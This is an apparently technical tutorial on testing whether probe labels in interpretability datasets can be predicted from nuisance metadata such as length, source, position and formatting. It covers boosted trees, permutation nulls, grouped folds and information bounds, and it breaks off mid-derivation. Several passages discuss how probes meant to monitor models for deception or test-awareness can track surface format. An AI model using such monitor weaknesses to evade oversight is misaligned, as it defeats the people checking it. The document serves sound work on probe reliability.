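# Predicting Probe Labels from Nuisance Metadata with Flexible Classifiers

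## Probes, nuisances and the nuisance-only classifier

A probe is a small classifier trained on a neural network's internal activations to predict a label, such as whether a sentence the network has just processed is true. Researchers commonly use probes to study what language models represent, and several groups want to use them to monitor models for deception. But a high probe score is easy to misread. If the true sentences in a dataset tend to be shorter than the false ones, or come from a different website, then length or website also predicts the label, and the probe may have picked up on that. Researchers can gauge this risk with little effort by training a second classifier on only the lengths, websites and similar details, with no access to the network, and measuring how well it predicts the label.

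### From a sentence to a probe

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a vector for each token, typically several thousand numbers long. These vectors are the activations. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, filled the template "The city of [city] is in [country]" with matching and mismatching countries, ran every statement through models of the LLaMA-2 family, and kept one activation per statement. For the 13-billion-parameter model they took it from layer 15, at the full stop. Each statement then amounts to a vector **a** and a label, true or false, and a simple probe computes

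p(true) = σ(**w** · **a** + b)

where **w** holds one weight per number in the activation, b is a constant, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. Logistic regression chooses the **w** and b that best fit the training statements. Marks and Tegmark also tried something simpler, with **w** equal to the average activation of the true statements minus the average of the false ones.

The probing dataset is the set of labelled inputs whose activations are used to train and test the probe. In *Probing Classifiers*, a review of the method, Belinkov points out that a probe's score depends on this dataset as well as on the probe and the network, and that researchers have hardly studied the effects of the dataset's size and composition. They should, because training finds whatever direction separates the two labels, even if that direction tracks sentence length rather than truth.

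A nuisance is a property of an item, such as its length or source, that the probe is not meant to detect. It becomes a confound when it is associated with the label in the dataset, so that a probe could use it instead of the intended property. The city statements have unusually few confounds because the template fixes nearly all of the wording. Still, Marks and Tegmark found a correlation of 0.85 between the truth of a statement and the log probability that LLaMA-2-70B assigns to it, so a probe trained on those statements alone might detect likely text rather than truth. Inserting "not" changes the correlation to −0.63. They also trained probes on the plain and negated statements together, where likelihood predicts the label much less well.

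### How nuisances come to predict the label

Most datasets are less tidy, usually because each class comes from a different source. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, reproduced the usual design for studying kinds of reasoning, with 250 deductive problems from one benchmark, 250 inductive ones from another and 250 abductive ones from a third. A linear probe on the model Qwen3-14B classified the kind of reasoning with 100% accuracy. A probe for the source benchmark necessarily also reached 100%, because each benchmark supplied exactly one class. When they subtracted from the activations everything that a regression could predict from source, number of answer options and response length, accuracy fell to about 33.5%, against 33.3% for guessing. This result is not enough to support their conclusion that format explains the entire separation.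 When source and label coincide, removing the source also removes the average difference between the classes, whatever caused it, including any real trace of reasoning mode. The design does establish that this dataset cannot be used to determine whether format or reasoning mode explains the separation.

Metadata can also reveal the label in news corpora. Verma (2026), in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, audited a popular fake-news dataset of 21,417 genuine articles from a single newswire and 23,481 articles from outlets that fact-checkers had flagged. The two classes share no values in the subject field. A classifier that used only this field reached a perfect F1 of 1.000 (F1 combines the share of fakes a classifier finds with the share of articles it labels fake that really are).

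A prompt's template, like its source, can be a nuisance that predicts the label. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, examined probes that are supposed to detect whether a model is being tested. The evaluation prompts came from benchmarks and had a median length of 248 characters, while the deployment prompts came from user chats and had a median of 113. After Devbunova matched the lengths and trained the probe, it classed 98.8% of the benchmark prompts and none of the chats as evaluation. But when a language model rewrote chat queries in benchmark layout, the probe classed 94.5% of them as evaluation too. Rewriting them in an academic tone without the layout had almost no effect. The labels of the reformatted queries are debatable, since a user's question with four answer options attached is arguably a test question, but the original training data could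 not have shown whether the probe detected evaluation or layout.

Some deception probes are deliberately trained on data in which the prompt template determines the label. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) attach the same factual statement to a system prompt that asks for either an honest or a deceptive persona, and drop the statement's last five tokens so that the probe cannot use its literal truth. This usefully holds the response constant, but it means the classes differ only in the prompt. Across 2,000 probes, the choice of prompt pair explained 70.6% of the variance in performance, while the choice of layer explained 2.7%. Natarajan and colleagues take this as a sign that the probes capture intent to deceive, but one would also expect this result if the probes responded to the wording of the prompt.

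Authorship can also be a nuisance variable. MedHallu, a medical benchmark, pairs a reference conclusion from a published dataset with a false answer written by a language model, so the two almost certainly differ in style. The simplest such difference is length. In another hallucination benchmark, HaluEval QA, hallucinated answers average 11.2 words and correct ones 2.3, according to *Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026). Azaria and Mitchell's True-False dataset, which many truth probes use, mostly avoids this problem. According to *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues, 2025), false statements on five of its six topics are true ones with a random substitution, and ChatGPT wrote both the true and the false sentences on the sixth. As a result, some of the false statements are absurd, such as one about a zebra that flies.

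Finally, the researcher chooses the token at which to take the activation, and this choice can affect the results. Marks and Tegmark noticed that activations at a statement's last word, unlike those at the full stop, sometimes clustered by that word, so statements ending in "China" grouped together whether or not they were true. In *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026), the accuracy of logistic-regression probes for film-review sentiment on Llama-3.1-8B fell from 87.4% at the prompt to 75.4% at the twentieth generated token. A dataset that takes one class from prompts and the other from generated text therefore adds a difference between the classes beyond the one being studied. How easily a probe could recover position depends on the architecture. *Give it Space! Explicit Disentangling of Positional and Semantic Representations in Encoders* (2026) reports that hidden states explain 99% of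 the variance in a token's position in the early layers of an encoder with absolute position encodings, but at most 32% in any layer of one with rotary encodings.

### Five families of nuisance

Nearly all of these details fit into five families, and each turns readily into columns of a table:

- Length: word count, character count, mean word length.
- Source: the dataset or publisher an item came from, its subject field.
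- Position: the index of the token read divided by the length of the text, whether that token belongs to the user's or the model's turn, whether it is the first token.
- Formatting: line breaks per character, curly quotes per character, number of answer options.
- Generation metadata: whether a person or a model wrote the item, which system prompt or template produced it, how many tokens the model had generated before the reading point.

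Published lists of nuisance columns are a good place to start. *Measuring Artifact Reliance in Machine-Generated Text Detectors* (2026) uses 27 surface columns, none of them based on word content, and *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) has a careful set of columns for position. The columns are different when the items are single tokens instead of texts. For example, the "metadata-only baseline" in *Learning to Read Out* (2026) includes a token's frequency, its character length and whether it begins with a space.

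Four invented items show what the table looks like.

| Item | Statement | Label | Words | Source | Token read | Final full stop | Writer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | The city of Lyon is in France. | true | 7 | gazetteer | full stop | yes | template |
| 1b | The city of Lyon is in Peru. | false | 7 | gazetteer | full stop | yes | template |
| 2a | Copper conducts electricity. | true | 3 | textbook | full stop | yes | person |
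| 2b | Copper is a metal that cannot carry an electric current under any conditions | false | 13 | chatbot log | last word | no | language model |

Only the five columns from "Words" to "Writer" count as nuisances. Items 1a and 1b have the same values in all five, so no classifier could use these columns to separate them. Items 2a and 2b differ in all five.

### The test

The nuisance-only classifier is a flexible model that predicts a probing dataset's labels from its table of nuisances, without the activations or the text. Gradient-boosted trees are one option; they add up many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors left by the trees before it. The classifier is trained on part of the table and tested on the held-out items, with both halves of any pair on the same side of the split. Its held-out performance is the nuisance-only score. Comparing this score with chance shows how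 well the nuisances predict the labels. If the probe does no better than the classifier on the same held-out items, its score is no evidence that it detects anything beyond the nuisances.

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) requires a similar comparison. It counts a probe as evidence of information inside the model only if the probe beats both the majority class and a classifier on the prompt text, and it reports the gap between the probe's peak score and the strongest baseline. Using the peak score favours the probe if the same held-out items are used to choose the layer and compute the score. *Represented but misread* (2026) evaluates 14 surface statistics with the same cross-validation as its probes, which is good practice because scores from different splits are not comparable. Both papers also use baselines built on the words themselves. These test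 something different, because words can carry the property the probe is meant to detect, while a line-break count mostly cannot.

### Four scores

Accuracy is the share of held-out items that a classifier labels correctly, so 7 right out of 10 is 0.7. It can overstate how much a classifier has learned when one label is more common. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) probes 100 prompts that split 42 to 58, and a classifier that always predicted the larger class would score 0.58 without having learned anything. Balanced accuracy averages the accuracies within each class. The same classifier gets 0 on the smaller class and 1 on the larger, so its balanced accuracy is 0.5.

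AUC is the chance that a random positive item gets a higher score than a random negative one, with ties counting half. If two true statements score 0.9 and 0.4, and two false ones score 0.6 and 0.2, three of the four true-false pairs are in the right order, so the AUC is 0.75. An AUC of 0.5 is chance, whatever the class sizes. Unlike accuracy, AUC does not depend on a cut-off. Servedio and colleagues list the original results of Azaria and Mitchell's probe on sentences generated by OPT-6.7b. At the last layer, its AUC was 0.759 but its accuracy was only 0.619, and moving the cut-off to about 0.87 raised accuracy to 0.705. Namjoo and colleagues prefer AUC for auditing datasets because high accuracy on two of their benchmarks was little more than the share of the majority class.

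Log loss, in bits, is the average of −log₂ of the probability that the classifier gave to the correct label. A classifier that gives the correct label 0.8 on three items and 0.2 on a fourth has a log loss of 0.82 bits. If it instead gave 0.99 on the three and 0.01 on the fourth, its accuracy would still be 0.75, but its log loss would rise to 1.67 bits, which is worse than the 1 bit it would get by always answering 0.5. Log loss is the only one of the four scores that penalizes misplaced confidence. It is also the one that can be used to estimate mutual information, the number of bits of uncertainty about the label that the nuisances remove.

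### Why one column at a time is not enough

Checking each column separately, for example by comparing average lengths or counting sources, can understate how well the columns predict the label together. On MedHallu, Namjoo and colleagues got an AUC of 0.710 from word count alone and 0.821 from six features of the answer together. *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) describes a dataset of responses graded from cold to warm, where word count alone identifies the right one of three classes 48.3% of the time and seven surface columns together do so 65.6% of the time. Columns can also predict the label jointly when none of them does so alone, which is an interaction confound. Separate checks cannot find an interaction confound, and a logistic regression on the raw columns can miss it too because it only adds up their separate effects, which is why the classifier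 needs to be flexible.

*Measuring Artifact Reliance in Machine-Generated Text Detectors* sensibly proposes using the joint score to decide whether a shortcut exists and the single-column scores to locate it. It also shows why the table should cover all the families. In two collections of human- and machine-written abstracts, four formatting columns gave AUCs of only 0.52 to 0.55, yet a gap in mean word length helped make the classes almost perfectly separable. A score at chance rules out only shortcuts that the chosen classifier can find in the table's columns.

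### What a probe could exploit

The nuisance-only score measures what a probe could exploit, but it doesn't show whether the probe does exploit it, because the nuisance-only classifier doesn't use the activations. A column may predict the label well but be hard to recover from the probed layer, or the probe may learn a different direction.

Ray Choudhury and Kalra (2023), in *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets*, tested how much probes for grammatical properties rely on memorisation. Many test items in their 17 datasets also occur in the training data, so a probe could succeed by memorising them. They removed the items that memorisation solves from a part-of-speech test set. A linear probe on a version of BERT, an early language model, with random weights then lost 71.9% of its accuracy. The same kind of probe on the trained BERT lost 15.5%, and part of even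 that loss may only mean that the remaining items are harder.

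## Fitting boosted trees to a table of nuisances

A nuisance-only score is worth reporting only if no held-out label could have influenced the classifier and the researcher knows what score the same procedure gets on meaningless labels. Most of the steps below help meet one of these conditions.

1. Build a table with one row per item, its label, and a column for each nuisance.
2. Turn categories into numbers and decide how to handle missing values.
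3. Put related items, such as both halves of a pair, in one group, and divide the groups into five folds.
4. Fit the classifier on four folds, choosing its settings within those four.
5. Predict the labels in the fifth fold. Rotate until every item has a held-out prediction, then compute accuracy, AUC and log loss.
6. Shuffle the labels and repeat everything from step 2 onwards, at least several hundred times.
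7. Report the score together with the shuffled scores, a p-value and an interval.

### Columns that contain the label

An item's identifier does not belong in the table. Datasets often store one class after the other, in which case a single split on the row number separates the classes perfectly. Paired datasets often give the true half of each pair the same suffix, as in the four-item table above, where both items ending in "a" are true. The network never processes the identifier, so a probe could not use it, and a high score from this column would be a false alarm.

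Sources and other categories must become numbers before most classifiers can use them. With a handful of sources, one yes/no column per source works well. With hundreds of sources this gets unwieldy, and a common alternative replaces each category with the average label of its items. Prokhorenkova, Gusev and colleagues (2017), in *CatBoost*, which introduced a boosting library of that name, show how this goes wrong. The usual formula is

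code = (sum of the labels in the category + *a* · *m*) / (number of items in the category + *a*)

where *m* is a prior guess, typically the average label, and *a* is its weight. Suppose every item has a category of its own, as with an identifier. With *a* = 1 and *m* = 0.5, every positive item gets a code of 0.75 and every negative item 0.25, so one split classifies the training set perfectly. If the codes come from the training items alone, each held-out item belongs to an unknown category and gets 0.5, and the classifier does no better than chance. But if the researcher computes the codes on the full dataset before splitting it, the held-out items also get 0.75 and 0.25. Held-out accuracy is then 100%, from a column that contains no information. Larger categories leak less, because an item's own label moves the code by only 1/(n + *a*) in a category of n items, but in a table of a few hundred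 rows many categories are small.

Leaving each item's own label out of its code does not prevent leakage, as Prokhorenkova and colleagues show. Suppose all 100 items of a balanced dataset share one category. Ignoring the prior, a positive item's code is 49/99, because 49 of the other 99 items are positive, while a negative item's code is 50/99. The codes therefore match the labels exactly. CatBoost avoids this by putting the training items in random order and encoding each one from the items before it. Held-out items get their codes from the whole training set.

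To check for leaks of this kind, Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025) recommend permuting the labels of the held-out fold and recomputing the columns. If any value in that fold changes, its column leaks. In *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, they fitted classifiers to the questions of visual benchmarks without the images. Their columns include averages of the answers in the training folds, which pass the check, but they had to exclude several columns of statistics that were looked up using the held-out question's own answer.

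Missing values can be informative. Only multiple-choice prompts have a number of answer options, so an empty cell in that column marks a prompt as free-form. XGBoost (Chen and Guestrin, 2016), another popular boosting library, handles empty cells inside the tree. At each split, it tries sending the items without a value left and then right, and keeps the direction that reduces the loss more. Logistic regression can't do this, so it needs a filled-in value, such as the training median, and an extra yes/no column for "missing".

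### One split by hand

Boosting maintains a score F for each item, and σ converts this score into the probability p that the item is positive. In a balanced dataset F starts at 0 and p at 0.5. Each tree then adds something to F. The logistic loss is log loss with natural logarithms, and for a single item its first and second derivatives with respect to F are

g = p − y
h = p(1 − p)

where y is 1 for a positive item and 0 for a negative one. So g, the gradient, is simply the error in the current probability, and h is largest, at 0.25, when the classifier is undecided.

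A tree sorts the items into leaves and adds one value, w, to the score of every item in a leaf. Let G and H be the sums of g and h over the items in that leaf. XGBoost's *Introduction to Boosted Trees* approximates the change in loss with a quadratic, Gw + ½(H + λ)w², where λ is a penalty on large values. The quadratic is lowest at

w = −G / (H + λ)

and substituting this value back in gives a measure of how much a split helps:

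gain = ½ [ G_L²/(H_L + λ) + G_R²/(H_R + λ) − (G_L + G_R)²/(H_L + H_R + λ) ] − γ

L and R are the left and right sides of the split, and γ is a fixed penalty for the extra leaf. The algorithm sorts the items by each column in turn, computes the gain at every threshold and makes the split with the largest gain. Because it evaluates only one column at a time, it can miss a label that depends purely on a combination of columns.

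Suppose there are eight items, four positive and four negative, with λ = 1 and γ = 0. One of the four short items is positive, and three of the four long items are. At the start every p is 0.5, so g is −0.5 for a positive item and +0.5 for a negative one, and h is 0.25 for all.

| Leaf | Positive | Negative | G | H | Leaf value | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 1 | 3 | +1 | 1 | −1/(1 + 1) = −0.5 | 0.38 |
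| Long | 3 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 1/(1 + 1) = +0.5 | 0.62 |

The gain from splitting on length is ½(½ + ½ − 0) = 0.5. Splitting on a formatting column that put two positives and two negatives on each side would give G = 0 in both leaves and a gain of 0, so the tree splits on length. The probabilities in the table assume a learning rate of 1. The learning rate multiplies every leaf value, so at 0.1 the scores would move by only 0.05, giving probabilities of 0.49 and 0.51.

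The next tree starts from the new probabilities. In the short leaf, G is now 0.51 and H is 0.94, so the leaf value is −0.26 and the probability falls to 0.32. Further trees bring it closer to 0.25, the share of positives among the short items. The penalty λ slows this convergence, especially in small leaves. With 100 items in the same proportions, the first leaf value would have been −0.96 instead of −0.5.

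Random labels would produce a gain of at least 0.5 almost half the time, so this gain is not evidence that length predicts the label. Of the 70 ways to assign four positive labels to eight items, 34 allow a split on length at least as good as this one. A real table has a dozen columns with many thresholds each, which gives the algorithm far more chances to find a good split by luck.

### Settings for 200 to 2,000 items

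For tables this small, the settings should mostly limit how much the trees can fit noise. The values below are starting points based on the algorithm's arithmetic and Chen and Guestrin's general advice, not on a benchmark of tables this small.

| Setting | 200 items | 2,000 items |
|---|---|---|
| Depth | 2 | 3 |
| Learning rate | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Minimum leaf size | 10 items | 20 items |
| λ | 1 | 1 |
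| Columns available to each tree | 70% | 70% |
| Number of trees | early stopping, at most 300 | early stopping, at most 1,000 |

Tree depth is the most important setting. A tree of depth 6 can have 64 leaves, and five-fold cross-validation on 200 items leaves 160 for training, an average of 2.5 per leaf. A tree of depth 2 has at most four leaves, with an average of at least 40 items each, and can still represent an interaction between two columns. Some libraries set the minimum leaf size as a floor on H instead of a number of items. An item with a predicted probability of 0.5 contributes 0.25 to H, so a floor of 2.5 requires ten items per leaf in the first tree and more in later trees, as the predictions move toward 0 or 1.

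Chen and Guestrin recommend a low learning rate because it reduces each tree's influence and leaves room for later trees to improve the model. They also recommend giving each tree a random subset of the columns, which their users report prevents overfitting even better than a random subset of the rows.

Early stopping chooses the number of trees. The researcher divides the four training folds into inner folds, again keeping groups together, and tracks the log loss on the inner held-out items as trees are added. Fitting stops when the loss has not improved for about 30 trees. The researcher then refits on all four training folds with the average best number of trees. The inner folds are needed because stopping at the lowest loss on the fifth fold would select the best of several hundred scores on the items that are supposed to test the classifier. Sometimes the best number of trees is zero,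 and the classifier then predicts the overall share of positives for every item, as it should when the nuisances don't predict the label.

### When a simpler model does better

Logistic regression on six columns estimates only seven numbers. It works well when each column's effect on the label runs in one direction throughout its range, for instance when longer answers are steadily more likely to be false. Trees approximate that slope with a series of steps, and the position of each step depends on the few items near it. With 200 items and an effect like this, logistic regression will usually predict better. Trees do better when very short and very long items are both likely to be false, or when length matters for one source and not for another, provided there are enough items to establish the pattern. Namjoo and colleagues chose logistic regression for their audits to avoid overfitting.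 They rescaled each column to unit variance and left the regularisation at its default strength.

Random forests are another option. As XGBoost's tutorial points out, they are the same kind of model as boosted trees and differ only in how they are trained. A forest fits its trees independently on resampled data and averages them, which makes the settings less important. When Brown and colleagues varied the number of trees from 200 to 2,000 and the maximum depth from 10 to unlimited, the ranking of the questions by predictability barely changed. Forests can do badly on log loss because fully grown trees end in leaves that contain a single class. A forest of 100 trees can therefore give the correct label a probability of exactly 0, which makes the log loss infinite. Setting a minimum leaf size and clipping the probabilities to between 0.01 and 0.99 both help prevent this.

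Since about 2022, researchers have also built pretrained models for tables. According to *Explaining Tabular Foundation Model Differences Through Meta-Features* (2026), these models take the labelled rows as part of their input and predict without any gradient updates for the task. *TabArena* (2025), a benchmark of 16 models on 51 datasets, found that pretrained models for small data and some other neural networks match or outperform boosted trees. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) compared the pretrained model TabPFN-3 with the best boosting library on 14 datasets of loan defaults. TabPFN-3 had the higher AUC on 13 of them, by 0.015 on average, and its relative advantage tended to be larger on smaller datasets.

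It is unclear whether this advantage extends to nuisance tables. *TabArena* does not yet cover tiny datasets or datasets whose items depend on each other, and paired probing datasets are often both. The trend in the credit data is also noisy, with the largest relative gain on a dataset of 100,000 rows. A difference of 0.015 would also be undetectable in a small audit. When Namjoo and colleagues audited 277 texts from RTE, a textual-entailment dataset, shuffled labels alone produced AUCs with a standard deviation of 0.046.

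A reasonable policy is to fit both logistic regression and boosted trees and choose the one with the lower log loss on the inner folds. Reporting whichever scores higher on the outer folds would exaggerate the result.

### Groups, shuffles and intervals

Related items must stay in one fold because splitting them can bias the score in either direction. If a dataset contains three paraphrases of each statement, all with the same label, a classifier trained on two of them can recognise the third by its source and approximate length, which makes the score too high. If the dataset contains pairs that share nuisance values but have opposite labels, a classifier trained on one item learns to predict the wrong label for the other, which makes the score too low. Grouping by scene, for example, lowered Brown and colleagues' random-forest score on the visual benchmark VSI-Bench from 43.0 to 38.8.

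The right way to group the data depends on what the probe has to generalise to. Grouping by publisher tests whether the nuisances predict labels for publishers the classifier has not seen, and it makes the publisher column useless for prediction. This test is appropriate if the researcher will also evaluate the probe on new publishers. But if the probe's training and test sets share publishers, the classifier's should too, or the test will miss a shortcut the probe could use.

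The permutation null shows how well the procedure scores when the nuisances are unrelated to the labels. The label shuffles must preserve the dataset's structure. In a paired dataset, a free shuffle would produce pairs with two true statements, which the real dataset cannot contain, so Namjoo and colleagues instead swap the two labels of each pair with probability one half. Where every item in a group has the same label, one can shuffle labels between whole groups. Each shuffle must also repeat every step that used the labels, including mean-label encoding, early stopping and the choice between learners. Otherwise the real score benefits from tuning that the shuffled scores lack.

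With B shuffles, the p-value is

p = (1 + number of shuffles that score at least as high as the real labels) / (1 + B)

Adding one to the numerator and denominator counts the real labelling as one of the possible labellings and prevents a p-value of zero. If 4 of 999 shuffles match or beat the real score, p is 5/1,000, or 0.005. With 2,000 shuffles, the smallest possible p is about 0.0005. With five outer folds, and five inner fits and a refit in each, 2,000 shuffles require 60,000 fits, which take 50 minutes at 0.05 seconds per fit. A few hundred shuffles are enough for a first look.

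A small p-value does not imply a serious confound. TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, has 790 pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer. Namjoo and colleagues got an AUC of 0.715 on it, while swapped labels gave 0.497 on average with a standard deviation of 0.017, so the real score is about 13 standard deviations above the null mean. On PIQA, a test of physical common sense, they got 0.509. This was also significant (p = 0.021) because the dataset is large and the null narrow, but a shortcut worth 0.009 of AUC gives little reason to worry.

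A cluster bootstrap gives an interval for the AUC. It draws as many groups as the dataset contains, with replacement, recomputes the AUC from the held-out predictions for their items, and repeats this a thousand times or more. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. Drawing single items would treat the two halves of a pair as independent and could misstate the uncertainty. The draws should come after cross-validation, since copies of a pair drawn beforehand could land in both the training and the test folds. The interval therefore leaves out the variation from refitting the classifier. Namjoo and colleagues report an interval of 0.688 to 0.738 for TruthfulQA and 0.501 to 0.515 for PIQA. On RTE the AUC was exactly 0.500, but the interval runs from 0.435 to 0.571, so RTE may well have a larger confound than PIQA.

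### Scores below chance

A nuisance-only classifier sometimes scores well below 0.5. This occasionally happens by chance with a small dataset, but two features of cross-validation cause it systematically.

Leave-one-out cross-validation trains on all items but one, tests on that one, and repeats this for every item. Suppose there are ten items, five positive and five negative, and a rule that always predicts the majority class of its training set. When the held-out item is positive, the training set has four positives and five negatives, so the rule predicts negative. The reverse happens when the held-out item is negative, so the rule is wrong all ten times and its accuracy is 0. Leave-one-out encoding leaks labels for the same reason.

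This bias affects real classifiers to the extent that they fall back on the average training label. Austin, Pe'er and Korem (2024), in *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation*, tested several on random columns and random labels, where a fair AUC would be 0.5. Logistic regression averaged 0.23, while random forests, which stay less close to the average label, got 0.48. On real data from 49 public datasets, the median AUC of logistic regression rose from 0.74 to 0.81 when they kept the class balance constant by removing one training item of the class opposite to each held-out item. The bias also favours weaker regularisation, which is a good reason not to use leave-one-out for early stopping.

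Larger folds weaken the effect, and folds with exactly the same class balance remove it. Austin and colleagues found that approximate balance is not always enough. Holding out five items at a time from a half-positive dataset still gave AUCs below 0.45, because five items cannot split evenly. In paired datasets, keeping each pair in one fold solves the problem by making every fold exactly half positive. For other datasets, one can compute the AUC within each fold and average the results, since a shift in all of a fold's predictions does not change their ranking. This is impossible with leave-one-out, where each fold has a single item.

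The other systematic cause is a nuisance that the dataset's makers have balanced. Suppose ten statements come from one newspaper, five true and five false, and a random split puts eight of them in the training set. If five of those eight are true, both held-out statements are false, and a classifier that has learned to associate the newspaper with truth gets both wrong. If three are true, both held-out statements are true, and a classifier that has learned the opposite association also gets both wrong. If four are true, the newspaper doesn't predict the label in the training set. So the column can only lower the score. The extreme case is a pair with one true and one false statement, split between the training and held-out sets. The remedy is to keep pairs together and, for larger balanced categories, to put the same proportion of true and false statements from each category in every fold.

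It would be a mistake to reverse the predictions and report an AUC of 0.3 as 0.7, because the negative association exists only between the two parts of a finite dataset and a probe could not use it on new items. One should instead compare the score with a permutation null that has the same bias. Shuffling labels freely keeps the overall number of true labels, so it reproduces the leave-one-out effect. But it does not keep five true and five false statements per newspaper, so it does not reproduce the effect of a balanced column. Shuffling within each newspaper preserves that balance and reproduces the effect.

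### Which columns are responsible

Once the joint score is above the null, the most direct way to find which columns to fix is to drop one, refit and note how far the score falls. On TruthfulQA, Namjoo and colleagues used two columns for negation, the number of negation words and whether the answer opens with one. Dropping the count lowered the AUC from 0.715 to 0.641, while dropping the opening lowered it only to 0.714. Dropping both lowered it to 0.592, much more than the two separate drops combined, because each column can partly stand in for the other. A small drop for a single column therefore doesn't show that the column is harmless. Dropping any one of several other columns changed the AUC by 0.005 or less, and in one case the AUC rose slightly. These changes are too close to the variation between random divisions into folds to rank the columns.

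Permutation importance does not require refitting the classifier. The researcher shuffles one column among the held-out items and measures how much worse the fitted classifier does. If word count and character count both predict the label, a classifier that uses both does only slightly worse when one is shuffled, so each seems unimportant. Shuffling also creates impossible items, such as a three-word answer with 400 characters, and the classifier's predictions for those are arbitrary.

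SHAP values divide each prediction among the columns. A column's value is the average change in the prediction when that column becomes known, over all the orders in which the columns could become known. This helps show why the classifier was so confident about a particular item. When columns are correlated, however, the division depends on how the method fills in the unknown columns and on which of two near-duplicates the trees happened to split on. A different random seed can move most of the credit from word count to character count while barely changing the predictions.

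For these reasons it is better to drop whole families of columns, such as everything about length, than single columns. Even this can mislead when the families overlap. If one source supplies all the long items, dropping either the source column or the length columns changes the score little, because the classifier can still use the other. Fitting the classifier on each family alone shows the overlap, since both families then score well.

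## From a held-out score to bits of label information

An AUC of 0.715 on TruthfulQA shows that the nuisances predict the label, but not how much of the label they account for. The AUC is also hard to compare with an accuracy from another audit. Converting the score to bits of mutual information helps with both problems.

### Entropy and mutual information

The entropy of a label Y is the lowest expected log loss that anyone can achieve knowing only how common each class is:

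H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y)

(From here on, H means entropy and not the sum of second derivatives in the boosting formulas.) A balanced binary label has an entropy of 1 bit, a 42-to-58 split 0.98 bits, and three equally common classes 1.585 bits. The conditional entropy H(Y|N) is the entropy that remains, on average, among items with the same nuisance values N. Mutual information is the difference:

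I(Y;N) = H(Y) − H(Y|N)

In the boosting example, a quarter of the short items and three quarters of the long items were positive. If those are the true proportions and half of all items are short, the label's entropy is 1 bit before the length is known and 0.811 bits after, so length carries 0.189 bits of information about the label. This is a small share of the bit, even though length allows 75% accuracy, because entropy falls slowly as the odds move away from even. A column that allowed 99% accuracy in the same way would carry 0.919 bits.

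One can also compute the information item by item. *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (2019) defines it as the average of log p(y|n)/p(y) over items. This log ratio is positive when the nuisances make an item's actual label more likely. A long positive item contributes log₂(0.75/0.5) = 0.585 bits, and a long negative item contributes log₂(0.25/0.5) = −1 bit. There are three long positive items for each long negative one, so the average is again 0.189 bits.

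### Log loss gives a lower bound

On a real dataset nobody knows p(y|n). A classifier provides its own probabilities, q(y|n), and its expected log loss on new items splits into two parts:

L(q) = E[−log₂ q(Y|N)]
= E[−log₂ p(Y|N)] + E[log₂ (p(Y|N)/q(Y|N))]
= H(Y|N) + E[D(p‖q)]

D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the predicted label probabilities from the true ones, for given nuisance values. It is never negative. Since ln x ≤ x − 1, the sum Σ p ln(q/p) is at most Σ p(q/p − 1) = Σ q − Σ p = 0, and D is minus that sum, converted to bits. Subtracting both sides from H(Y) gives

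H(Y) − L(q) = I(Y;N) − E[D(p‖q)] ≤ I(Y;N)

For any classifier, label entropy minus expected log loss is a lower bound on the information that the metadata carries about the label. The gap equals the average KL divergence between the true label probabilities given the metadata and the classifier's predicted probabilities.

The bound applies to the expected loss on new items. Training loss is not a valid substitute, because a classifier that had memorised its training labels would have a loss near zero, which would wrongly suggest a full bit of label information. Even held-out loss is an average over a finite sample and can be too low by chance. The cluster bootstrap from the previous section estimates this uncertainty if each item's log loss replaces its rank.

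### Overconfident trees

The table below shows the results of four classifiers on the short and long items. All four predict "positive" for long items and "negative" for short ones, and differ only in their confidence.

| Probability given to the predicted label | Accuracy | Log loss (bits) | Estimated information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.62 | 75% | 0.864 | 0.136 |
| 0.75 | 75% | 0.811 | 0.189 |
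| 0.90 | 75% | 0.944 | 0.056 |
| 0.95 | 75% | 1.136 | −0.136 |

The first row shows the boosted model after one tree, whose predictions are too cautious, making the estimate 0.053 bits too low. Overconfidence lowers the estimate more. At 0.95 the estimate is negative, even though the classifier ranks the items as well as possible. True information can't be negative, so a negative estimate means only that the classifier predicts worse than the overall label shares do.

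Boosted trees tend to become overconfident when trained for too many rounds. Each tree reduces the training loss, and once the trees have fit the real pattern, they can only reduce it further by pushing predictions for training items closer to their labels. The leaf values then reflect noise, and held-out items that land in those leaves get extreme probabilities. Early stopping on log loss reduces this overconfidence but doesn't always remove it.

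Recalibration maps the classifier's scores to better probabilities, using items the classifier was not trained on. Temperature scaling divides every score F by a constant T before applying σ. In the last row F is ±2.94, and T = 2.68 changes the predicted probability from 0.95 to 0.75, which recovers the full 0.189 bits. Platt scaling uses σ(aF + b) and can also correct a shift in the scores. Isotonic regression fits a step function that never decreases. *Information Leakage Detection through Approximate Bayes-optimal Prediction* (2024), which estimates mutual information from log loss in the same way, uses these three methods plus beta calibration and histogram binning.

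As with early stopping, the map must come from the training folds. The researcher can fit T to the predictions for the inner held-out items and then divide the scores in the fifth fold by T. Isotonic regression fitted to the 40 items of the fifth fold could produce several hundredths of a bit from noise alone. For a table of 200 items, temperature or Platt scaling is safer because it estimates only one or two numbers. Isotonic regression can also output a probability of exactly 0 or 1, which again requires clipping. Like every other step that uses labels, recalibration belongs inside the permutation loop.

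### What an accuracy implies

Many papers report only an accuracy, which still limits the information. For a binary label, let e(n) be the probability of the less common label among items with nuisance values n. The best possible classifier always predicts the more common one, so its error rate ε is the average of e(n). The conditional entropy is the average of H₂(e(n)), where

H₂(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e)

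This curve is concave, so the average of H₂(e(n)) is at most H₂(ε). Between 0 and ½ it also never drops below the straight line 2e, so the average is at least 2ε. Together,

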